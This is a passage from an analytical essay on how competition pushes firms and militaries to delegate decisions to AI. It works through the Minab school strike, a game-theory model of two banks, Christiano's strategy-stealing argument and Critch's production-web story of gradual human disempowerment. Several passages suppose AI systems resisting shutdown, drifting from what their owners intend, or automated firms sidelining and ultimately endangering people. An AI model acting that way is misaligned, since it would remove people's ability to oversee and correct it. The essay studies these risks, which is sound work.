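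The evidence that AI speeds up planning is fairly strong, although most of it comes from officials and suppliers who want to show the system works. There is much less evidence that faster planning wins wars. The United States had far more air power than Iran with or without AI, so the campaign is a poor test of whether a military that delegates more would beat an equal opponent that delegates less.

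### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported that 157 people died, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base, and the American database still listed it as one. According to the legal site Just Security, officers reportedly drew up the target from that record without checking it against current images.

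Early accounts blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on the Iranian school. Albergotti's sources thought that AI might have prevented it, because public records showed the school and satellite images showed its new walls. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the causes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, adds that an analyst had recorded the changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

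The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, and the role of AI was unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believed a person had made the final decision. If the investigators' reported findings are right, nobody chose to hand the checking to AI; staff assumed the software did it, and officers kept approving targets that neither people nor software had checked properly.

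An AI system that better represented people's values would probably not have helped. Everyone involved presumably agreed that the military should not attack a school, but a system that shared this value and had only the outdated record would have had no reason to object. It would have needed accurate data, or a rule requiring someone to look for it.

After the strike, the command tightened its procedures and began using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well prevent similar errors, since software can compare thousands of images with older ones. But the military responded to an error partly blamed on reliance on AI by giving AI more of the checking.

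Competition does not explain every human check that disappeared. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense had cut it back dramatically. Another secretary could have kept the office at its earlier size.

### How strong the pressure on states is

States rarely disappear. Conquest has eliminated very few since 1945, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's government within seven months. In Price equation terms, nearly all change among states must therefore come from states altering their own practices, and very little from the failure of states that do not. Wars between major powers are also rare, so a defence ministry may go decades without a real test of how it makes decisions, whereas a trading firm learns every day whether a faster algorithm earns more.

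Ministries act instead on estimates of what their rivals can do, and these may be too high. Texas National Security Review's *New Tech Old Traps* (2026), a podcast episode about an article on military innovation, discusses how consistently policymakers described new weapons such as rail guns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons as revolutionary, and how they now describe AI the same way. Weak feedback does not remove the pressure to adopt AI, because a ministry that underestimates a rival may lose a war, while one that overestimates it wastes money. A cautious ministry may therefore adopt AI on little evidence.

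How hostile the rivals are also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mathematically models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, the trailing state waits to use the technology until it has caught up with the leader if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. When hostility is high, it may use the technology sooner.

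In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes that there is an arms race in AI. AI takes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget, and Scharre thinks the real competition is over which military can adopt the technology successfully. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but by the Second World War Japan and the United States had learned to use it better. A military that learns where people improve decisions could therefore outperform one that removes them everywhere.

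Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep people in command, and the most practical is reliability. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. The software has probably improved since then. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* said that it leaves the final strike to a person because the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. They do this even though Ukraine is fighting for its survival and should feel more pressure to delegate than almost any other state. This reason will weaken as accuracy improves.

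Commanders also want to avoid starting or widening a war by mistake. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war. Such speed endangers both sides, so a state may keep people in charge even if its rival does not. Scharre expects delegation to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. He proposes "circuit breakers" because a complete ban on autonomous weapons seems unrealistic.

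Militaries also keep people in decisions because a court can try an officer for an unlawful attack but cannot try a machine. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, called for weapons that let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Such a rule can keep a person in the procedure without giving them time to think. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people come to rely on what the machine tells them. An officer who approves a target after a few seconds is still legally responsible for it, so a military can meet the demand for responsibility and still gain most of AI's speed.

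## A worked model of the choice to delegate, and where values enter it

Firms and armed forces weigh what they would lose to a rival against what human judgement is worth to them. A small game with invented numbers makes it easier to see where values enter that comparison. In game theory, a game lists each player's choices and what each player gets from every combination of them.

### Two banks

Two banks share a market worth 100 points of revenue a year. Each can keep people in charge by requiring a loan officer to approve every loan, or delegate the decisions to an AI system. If the banks make the same choice, they split the revenue 50 to 50. If only one delegates, it gains g = 20 points from the other, so the split is 70 to 30.

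The banks' principals, here their owners, also have reasons other than revenue to want people in charge. Some think borrowers deserve a person's judgement, and others do not trust the AI. Let v be the value they place on keeping people in charge, measured in points of revenue, and suppose v is 10. A bank's payoff is its revenue, plus v if it keeps people in charge. The table gives bank A's payoff first and bank B's second.

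| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 60, 60 | 40, 70 |
| **A delegates** | 70, 40 | 50, 50 |

If A's owners expect B to keep its loan officers, A gets 60 by keeping its own and 70 by delegating. If they expect B to delegate, A gets 40 by keeping them and 50 by delegating. Delegating is 10 points better in both cases. In symbols, A compares

- 50 + g with 50 + v if B keeps people in charge,
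- 50 with 50 − g + v if B delegates.

Delegating is better in both comparisons whenever g is greater than v. B's owners face the same payoffs, so both banks delegate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would have had if both had kept their officers. Neither bank gains the 20 extra points, because neither has a slower rival to take them from.

Like the trading firms in the race for speed, the banks face a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two prisoners separately. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both testify than if both stay silent. The banks face this dilemma whenever v is between zero and g. If v were zero, they would lose nothing by delegating, and if it were above 20, both would keep their officers.

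### What a perfectly faithful AI would advise

Suppose each bank asks an AI system what to do, and the system represents the bank's owners perfectly. Using the exact value of v, which is 10, it recommends delegating. The payoffs already included v, so knowing it precisely does not change the recommendation. The owners miss out on 60 points because of the other bank's choice, which their own AI does not control. If the other bank's AI represents its owners equally well, it gives the same advice.

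Disagreement among the owners need not change this. Suppose a third of them value human approval at 25 points and the rest at 2.5, so the average is still 10. An AI system could describe this split accurately, but the bank would still need one loan policy, and both a majority vote and the average favour delegating.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved a more extreme version of this result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their games, each person (the principal) hands all choices to one machine agent. They distinguish problems of control, where an agent does not do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do not work well together. They proved that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes, the only stable outcome can be almost as bad as possible.

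Their measure of the damage is the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the actual one, divided by the difference between the players' best and worst payoffs. For the two banks this is (60 − 50) / (70 − 40), or a third. If v were 19, just below g, it would be 19 / 21, or about 90%. By this measure, the owners therefore lose most when they value human approval almost enough to keep it.

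Sourbut and colleagues add in a footnote that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma. Agents that were better at cooperating, for example because they could make binding promises to each other, would not be in one. An AI system could have this ability without being faithful to a principal, and vice versa.

An AI system that also gave weight to the other bank's owners might advise differently. Whatever the other bank does, a bank that delegates leaves its own owners 10 points better off and the other bank's owners 20 points worse off. A system that gave the other bank's owners more than half the weight it gave its own bank's owners would advise keeping the loan officers. In general, that relative weight must exceed 1 − v/g. If better AI raised g to 40, the weight would have to exceed three quarters.

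*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of bargaining between humanity and an AI whose payoff combines its own goal with human welfare. Once people can no longer withhold anything the AI needs or seriously harm it, they stay as well off as before AI only if it gives enough weight to their welfare. If the AI's demand for resources has no limit, the weight needed approaches 100% as the AI becomes more capable.

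Existing language models differ widely in how they handle such dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on weapons that kill without human confirmation or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Across all 490 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the action that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. The average was 47%.

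Newer models have replaced many of these, and the scenarios involved no real money or weapons. Still, the results limit the claim that a faithful AI advises delegating. The claim holds for a system that pursues its principal's payoff, but some models evidently give weight to the other side's payoff or to the joint result. If one bank followed a model like that and its rival followed one more focused on its own bank's payoff, the first bank would get 40 and the rival 70.

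### When better knowledge of values changes the choice

Knowledge of values matters if the decision makers had v wrong. Suppose the managers of both banks acted on a v of 10 because they never asked the owners, and an AI system then interviews every shareholder and finds that v is actually 25. Keeping people in charge now gives a bank 75, compared with 70 for delegating, if its rival keeps people too, and 55, compared with 50, if the rival delegates. So both banks keep their loan officers.

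The correction has this effect only if it moves v past g. If the true value of v were 18, the banks would still delegate, but their owners would know more exactly what they were giving up. A correction can also lead the banks to start delegating, as it would if the managers had believed that v was 25 and the system showed that it was 10.

A bank can also decide separately for each type of loan. Suppose that 15 of the 20 points of g come from small loans and 5 from mortgages, while 2 of the 10 points of v come from small loans and 8 from mortgages. A bank that makes one decision for all its lending delegates everything. An AI system that can tell how much the owners care about each type of loan would advise the bank to delegate small loans, where g exceeds v by 15 to 2, and keep loan officers for mortgages, where v exceeds g by 8 to 5. If both banks do this, each gets 58 instead of 50. The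 owners recover most of what they lose in the dilemma, without any agreement between the banks.

Customers and governments can change the choice even if v stays at 10. Suppose that when only one bank keeps its loan officers, customers who want a person's judgement move 12 points of revenue to it. The delegating bank's share falls from 70 to 58, and the other bank's rises from 30 to 42. Keeping people in charge then becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does. The same is true if a government instead charges a penalty of 12 points for delegating.

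| Case | Both keep | Lone delegator | Lone keeper | Both delegate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 | Delegate |
| True v is 25 | 75 | 70 | 55 | 50 | Keep |
| Customers move 12 points | 60 | 58 | 52 | 50 | Keep |
| Penalty of 12 points | 60 | 58 | 40 | 38 | Keep |

The customers' move and the penalty must each exceed g − v, which is 10 points. With a penalty of 8, both banks would still delegate and would get 42 points each, so a penalty that is too small costs the banks money without returning decisions to people.

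### When a faithful AI encourages delegation

Owners value a loan officer partly as protection against a system that ignores their wishes. Suppose they distrust the available AI and value human approval at 25 points. Both banks keep their officers and get 75. A developer then offers a system that represents the owners well enough to reduce that value to 8. Since 20 exceeds 8, both banks delegate.

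If the owners' confidence is justified, the new system provides the other 17 points, and each bank gets 50 + 17 = 67. The owners are still worse off than with the less faithful AI, because their distrust of it had kept both banks from delegating. If their confidence is misplaced, they get only 50.

Evidence from software development suggests that people do delegate more as they gain experience with an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it work without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that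 better models were not the only cause.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Trust may not explain all of the change. Some users may have switched off a default that annoyed them, and people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a smaller study that asked people about their reasons, reports that participants' comfort with letting an agent draft emails for them rose from around 5.7 to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale. They explained that the agent had become more predictable and worked the way they wanted. This is close to a direct observation of v falling, although comfort with delegating emails may not carry over to loans.

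A veto can also make delegation more attractive. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played firms that could let a self-learning algorithm set their prices. They delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Prices were also lower than when participants set all prices themselves, so delegation made competition between the firms tougher.

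Owners who trust an AI system may check it less, which gives its developer less reason to keep it faithful. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as less frequent checking. Developers choose between safe and unsafe systems, and users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, given that each check has a cost. Over time, users may come to avoid unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems, or widely adopt safe ones. Safe systems prevail only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough that users can still do it occasionally. The model leaves out competition between users, which would give each of them another reason to skip the checks.

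Keeping a person in charge can also become more expensive as AI improves. Suppose properly checking a loan takes £1 worth of an officer's effort, and the bank pays a bonus for each correct decision. If checking raises the officer's accuracy by 10 percentage points, a £10 bonus covers the effort. If a better AI means checking adds only 0.1 points, the bonus has to be £1,000. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem affects any payment rule based only on accuracy. They propose a payment scheme with audits that keeps people putting in effort at a limited cost, however accurate the AI becomes. Without such a scheme, a bank may pay loan officers and still get approvals that nobody has properly checked.

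### Choice and selection

v affects what the banks choose, but it is not money they can spend. Suppose that A's owners value human approval at 25 points and B's owners do not care about it. A keeps its loan officers and gets a payoff of 55, which is better than the 50 it would get by delegating. But A's revenue is 30 and B's is 70, and B can spend the difference on advertising, lower interest rates and better AI.

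Now consider a market with many banks. Banks that keep people in charge hold 90% of the revenue and grow 5% a year, and banks that delegate hold 10% and grow faster. The two groups draw level after t years, where

0.9 × 1.05^t = 0.1 × (1 + r)^t

and r is the delegators' growth rate. If the delegators grow 10% a year, this takes about 47 years. If they grow 30% a year, it takes about 10, and after 20 years they hold almost 90% of the market. This is selection in the strict sense, since no owner has to stop valuing human approval for it to happen.

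The banks that keep people in charge do not fail in this example. Their revenue grows about tenfold over 47 years, and only their share of the market shrinks. But a growth rate of 30% cannot last for decades. Once the market stops growing, the delegators can expand only by taking customers from the other banks, whose revenue then falls too.

The threshold for changing what owners choose therefore differs from the threshold for removing the delegator's growth advantage. When customers move 12 points to the lone keeper, keeping people in charge becomes the better choice for owners with a v of 10, but the delegator still earns 58 and the keeper 42. If one bank has owners with a v of 5, it will delegate and grow faster than the others. Removing its revenue advantage would take a 20-point move by customers or a government penalty of 40. Better information about v does not affect this advantage,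 because it changes neither bank's revenue.

Mohseni describes the same kind of selection among AI systems. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, variants that care about people last only while someone reliably imposes losses on the variants that don't. Monitors can impose these losses, as can developers who retire a misaligned system or customers who abandon it.

### The assumptions that carry the result

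In the game, the whole advantage of delegating comes out of the rival's revenue. In reality, some of it is new value, such as saved salaries or loans to reliable borrowers whom an officer would have turned away. Suppose that n of the 20 points are new. Each bank then gets 50 + n if both delegate, compared with 60 if both keep people in charge. Once n exceeds 10, the owners of both banks are better off if both delegate, so the dilemma disappears. An AI system that recommends delegating is then giving them good advice by their own standards, although people outside the banks may still lose influence.

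In this game, a bank without a rival would keep its loan officers. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) studies a similar decision, in which one person hands a long project to a cheaper but less reliable AI controller. Each incident makes further incidents more likely, so the person may take control back when the risk grows too large. A bank with a rival could also lose 20 points of revenue by taking control back.

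Another assumption is that delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this holds for AI development as a whole, because an actor that speeds up while others hold back may capture an entire market, and one that holds back while others speed up becomes obsolete. That argument depends on early movers gaining a large and lasting advantage, which is more plausible in developing AI models than in mortgage lending. Where people still make better decisions than AI, g is negative, and a bank that delegates loses money as well as v.

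The value of keeping people in charge may also depend on what the rival does. If both banks employ loan officers, they can hire from each other, colleges go on training new ones, and borrowers still expect a person. Suppose v is 25 when both banks keep their officers but only 10 when one bank does so alone. If B keeps its officers, A gets 75 by keeping its own and 70 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 40 by keeping its officers and 50 by delegating. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both banks keep people in charge and one in which both delegate. Faithful AI systems could help the banks reach the first outcome by giving each good reason to believe that the other's owners also prefer people in charge.

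*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race with this structure. Two firms choose between safe and unsafe development, and an unsafe firm risks a disaster that wipes out its payoff. Against a safe rival, a safe firm expects 59 points and an unsafe firm expects 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, so safety is the better choice when the risk of disaster exceeds about 52%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe firm expects only 5.4 points and an unsafe firm expects 68 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, so safety is better only when the risk exceeds about 92%. When the risk is between these two levels, each firm does best by making the same choice as its rival.

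The banks also choose only once and cannot sign contracts. If they could see and respond to each other's choices over many years, restraint might last. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint can last between two AI developers that share a risk of disaster, but that racing is the only outcome that lasts in their model when that risk is low.

### Published models of firms, users and groups

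The closest published model, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), concerns the replacement of workers who are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. Suppose a worker earns 100, AI does the same work for 70, and each layoff removes 50 of spending, split evenly between the industry's two firms. A firm that lays off a worker saves 30 and loses 25 in sales, so it goes ahead. When both firms do this, each saves 30 but loses 50 in sales.

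In the simplest version, where every task is equally easy to automate, this is a prisoner's dilemma and each firm replaces its entire workforce. Owners and workers both lose money, and they can all foresee it. Full knowledge of everyone's interests therefore does not prevent the loss, which agrees with the result for the two banks, even though v plays no part here. A monopolist would bear the full loss of 50, so it would stop automating. The problem grows with the number of competitors. It also grows as AI becomes more productive, because each firm then hopes to win customers from the others.

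Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a proposal close to value-representative AI, in which every worker has an AI agent that bargains for them. Better severance pay makes firms automate less and gives laid-off workers more to spend. But much of the harm falls on rival firms, which have no part in these negotiations, so the bargaining reduces excess automation without eliminating it. Only a tax on each automated task eliminates it. In the example, the tax would be 25, the loss each layoff imposes on the other firm.

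The model is limited as evidence about delegation because it concerns layoffs, and a bank could dismiss many clerks while a person still approved each loan. The result also depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they found equally well-paid work, there would be no excess automation, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individual users deciding whether to check an AI system's output. Skipping the check can make sense for each user, but if most users skip it, shared standards of accuracy decline. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that users can settle into "lock-in", a state that is hard to leave because everyone's habits support it. Communication, social norms and institutions can prevent this by committing users to check.

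Research on cooperation within groups suggests the opposite. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which groups had to reach a common goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to act for them. Delegation also raised cooperation in public goods games, where each member typically does better by contributing nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. One tentative explanation, from a model, is that people who program an agent can err when writing the program, while people who play directly can err in every round.

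The review also covers models of group decisions in which artificial delegates stand in for absent members. The delegates spread influence more evenly, satisfied minorities more often and produced results close to those of full turnout. These findings count against any general claim that delegation undermines cooperation or representation. But the members of these groups were making a decision together or sharing a common fund, and none could put another out of business by delegating faster.

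## Whether people lose power when the AI they delegate to serves them faithfully

The two banks in the worked model stopped requiring human approval, but their owners still decided what to do with the profits. If an AI system lends money exactly as the owners would wish, the owners have handed over work but kept their power. Wealthy families often have fund managers run their investments for decades without losing influence.

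According to this objection, competition will take people out of individual decisions, but they will not lose power as a result. If this is right, better alignment is at least part of the remedy, because people risk less when they delegate to a more faithful AI system.

Whether people lose power depends partly on what keeping power means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes effective human agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By this standard, bank owners who can change their AI system's goals or replace it have kept their power, even if they never review a loan. But people can lose this practical ability and still have formal authority.

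Economists make a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* applies this distinction to AI systems that choose which options managers see. Managers still sign off on the decisions, but the system may hold much of the real authority. The paper also cites economist Wouter Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A perfectly faithful system meets this condition by definition, so its principal can safely give it real authority as long as it stays faithful.

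### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how people with intent-aligned AI systems would fare against AI systems that pursue other goals. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI system controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned system. If that system gains influence by investing, doing research or lobbying, each group's aligned AI can do the same. Each group should then do as well as the unaligned system, so people together should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

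The strategy-stealing assumption is that people with aligned AI can copy any method a rival uses to gain influence, and so keep their share of it. The reasoning is exact for a simple game in which 100 players with identical options divide a fixed total. Suppose 99 of the players are groups of people with aligned AI and the other is an unaligned AI system. If the number of options is finite, the game has an equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy and each expects 1/100 of the total. No player can gain by being the only one to switch, so if the 99 groups follow this strategy, the unaligned system gets at most 1/100 on average whatever it does, and people keep at least 99/100.

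A bank can keep its own goals without having a person approve each loan. If a rival delegates its lending decisions to AI, the bank can copy that method by using an AI system that faithfully serves the bank's goals. A bank that insists on loan officers is choosing not to copy its rival.

The real world differs from the simple game, and Christiano and later critics have described several ways in which the assumption could fail:

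- Making an AI system faithful may cost time and money that a less careful rival saves.
- The 99 groups may quarrel, or obey laws and customs that the rival ignores.
- People need food, air and protection, and the rival may not.
- People may care more about the near future and spend resources that the rival would save. Christiano thought this might cost them influence once without changing the overall pattern.
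- Some people may not try. They may give their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Critics drew different conclusions from such lists. One thought the assumption was so far from true that researchers should stop thinking about it, while Christiano treated it as a reasonable starting point.

Another dispute was about which of a person's wishes a faithful system should follow. A system that defers to its user's immediate wishes will also follow the user's mistakes, which could put the user behind a rival that makes fewer. Christiano replied that the relevant wish is broad, something like a wish to make money and keep control of the company that earns it, and that the system should follow what the user would want after reflection. This helps the system compete, but if it believes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it may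 resist when the user tries to switch it off. The user's goals might then be met while the user loses control. Christiano answered that people also want to stay in control, so a system that understood them well would normally let them.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 post by the researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story about automated firms. Software companies sell assistants that analyse a firm's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and firms that do not use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade with one another faster than firms run by people can, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

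After a while, even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms still serve people or only keep them content. Regulators cannot follow what the firms do, and courts see no harm because prices have fallen. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. In the end the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

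Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same result. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and countries with strict reporting rules loosen them or decline. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. As a harmless example, a group walking to a restaurant will probably arrive even if one member wanders off and another takes the lead.

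On this view, aligning or shutting down a single AI system would not stop the process. Critch suggests reducing the pressure to compete and giving all the agents involved strong preferences against sidelining people. AI systems that represent people's values could help with those preferences but would not reduce the pressure to compete.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano pointed out that an aligned firm would also automate, trade and produce at full speed, and asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders. He argued that if food and oxygen became scarce, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories, and an aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board. The story describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of their training, which suggests that their AI systems were misaligned all along.

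In reply, Critch described a board whose automated chief executive obeys it throughout. At first the board meets regularly with the system to correct its course. The meetings are slow, and rival firms have stopped holding them, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings. Critch called this a failure of bargaining, which antitrust law could make harder to avoid.

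Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because small errors can add up. Suppose each step in a long chain of decisions preserves 99.99% of the board's intentions. If the losses compound and nobody corrects them, about 37% is left after 10,000 steps, and practically nothing after a million.

Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned, because a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they want is a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. Another participant suspected that the two researchers were imagining different meetings. In that participant's view, if a few people could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and the board was careless to stop, but if correcting it took as much work as training it, it was badly misaligned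 from the start.

Another objection was that governments would intervene. A few powers control most of the world's economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and there are few enough leaders to reach a deal. Critch was less confident, and estimated a 10% or higher chance that a race between cultures ends in human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a single power taking over the world.

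Christiano's argument is stronger if the AI systems are perfect. Critch describes the chief executive in his production web story as highly aligned but imperfect, so the story does not show that people lose power to delegates that serve them perfectly. But bargaining can fail even with perfect delegates, as in the two-bank game, where perfectly faithful advisers led both banks to an outcome their owners disliked. The owners each lost 10 points but kept their banks. Showing that they could also lose their banks would require a game in which the losses keep growing.

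### Two teams, and whether the cost ends

In a 2025 forum exchange about the gradual disempowerment thesis, a defender of the thesis imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, with the people in charge at the start. Every week each team decides whether its people should stay in charge, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided that its people are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

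A critic asked why only one team should survive, and argued that B's condition puts it at very little disadvantage. B's AI can gather power in the same way as A's, without asking anyone's permission. It only has to keep B's people alive and let them decide what the resources are eventually for. The critic estimated that feeding everyone in the world costs around 1% of global output, a share that would shrink as AI grew the economy. The critic concluded that B would have almost a 50% chance even if only one team could survive.

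Another participant answered that people want more than food, and that living as well as they do today would take far more than 1% of current output. The critic replied that the argument was only about the cost of keeping people physically alive. Even keeping them alive will take a larger share of the rivals' resources if competition is fiercest early, before AI has made the economy much larger.

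The critic also considered what happens if the teams do not yet know how to make their AI faithful. Suppose B is somewhere between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. B spends one month on alignment, which works half of the time. To win, B must have started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with a faithful AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it would be if B already knew how to make its AI faithful. This is a large reduction, but it happens only once.

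Checking that an AI system is faithful may remain expensive even if the system is faithful, and competitors who skip the checks will move faster. An AI that tries to do what people want might offer to build a successor that has a 90% chance of being faithful and would probably outcompete its rivals. Under enough pressure, people would accept. If they accepted seven such offers, the chance that every successor was faithful would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

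Over time, a single delay reduces a team's share of resources much less than falling further behind every year. Suppose the teams start with equal resources, and A's resources double every year. If B loses a month at the start and then grows as fast as A, it holds about 49% of the total from then on. If B instead falls behind A by a further 5% every year, its share drops to about 37% after ten years and 7% after fifty.

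Lasting harm may begin well before AI systems run whole organisations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. Such teams could win by working faster, even if their results do not reflect their members' values, and more of the economy would then follow values that nobody on the teams holds. Faithful assistants would prevent this, so the risk is a reason to build them. It counts against the objection only if faithful assistants are persistently slower than unfaithful ones.

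In the same forum exchange, a participant compared two companies with equal budgets. One spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and $5,000 on five AI workers, and the other spends $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors would choose the second. The critic agreed that people might soon lose their jobs, but did not think this decided who would be in control. The second company can answer to human owners without employing any people. The participant summed up what remained as a world in which most people lose control and a few keep it.

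### Power for a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post responding to the thesis, reaches a similar conclusion by asking who would receive the income from AI. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own shares and other assets, and faithful AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems were allowed to earn wages, they might not earn much, because firms could add computing power until wages fell towards the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax those wages. Income would therefore stay with people, though mostly with a few of them.

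The post applies the same reasoning to governments. Citizens would lose influence once their work was no longer needed, but it is hard to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose theirs. They are few, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could reward the others for showing restraint. The post puts the chance that everyone loses power despite solved alignment at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, and the post describes itself as rough notes.

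Others treat power concentration as a danger in its own right. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues the goals of particular people, so it will produce bad results if those people are thoughtless or malicious. It also questions whether anyone could be trusted with so much power. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that a small elite could gain control through gradual changes as well as through a deliberate seizure of power. Almost everyone else would then have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

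*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could decide better. Refusing to hand over control could then be a serious mistake, like leaving major decisions to a ten-year-old. The process would also be gradual, so people could study it as it happened and use AI to help them respond. But waiting is risky if people lose the means to respond along the way. For example, workers who can strike today may have no leverage in ten years.

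Jan Kulveit, the first author of the thesis, replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British state still does much of its work in the king's name. Its tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in how that money was spent, but now they have almost none. Kulveit expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution more than the people who nominally lead it. If the American government's AI systems served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and other institutions and citizens would resist.

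David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the thesis, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others.

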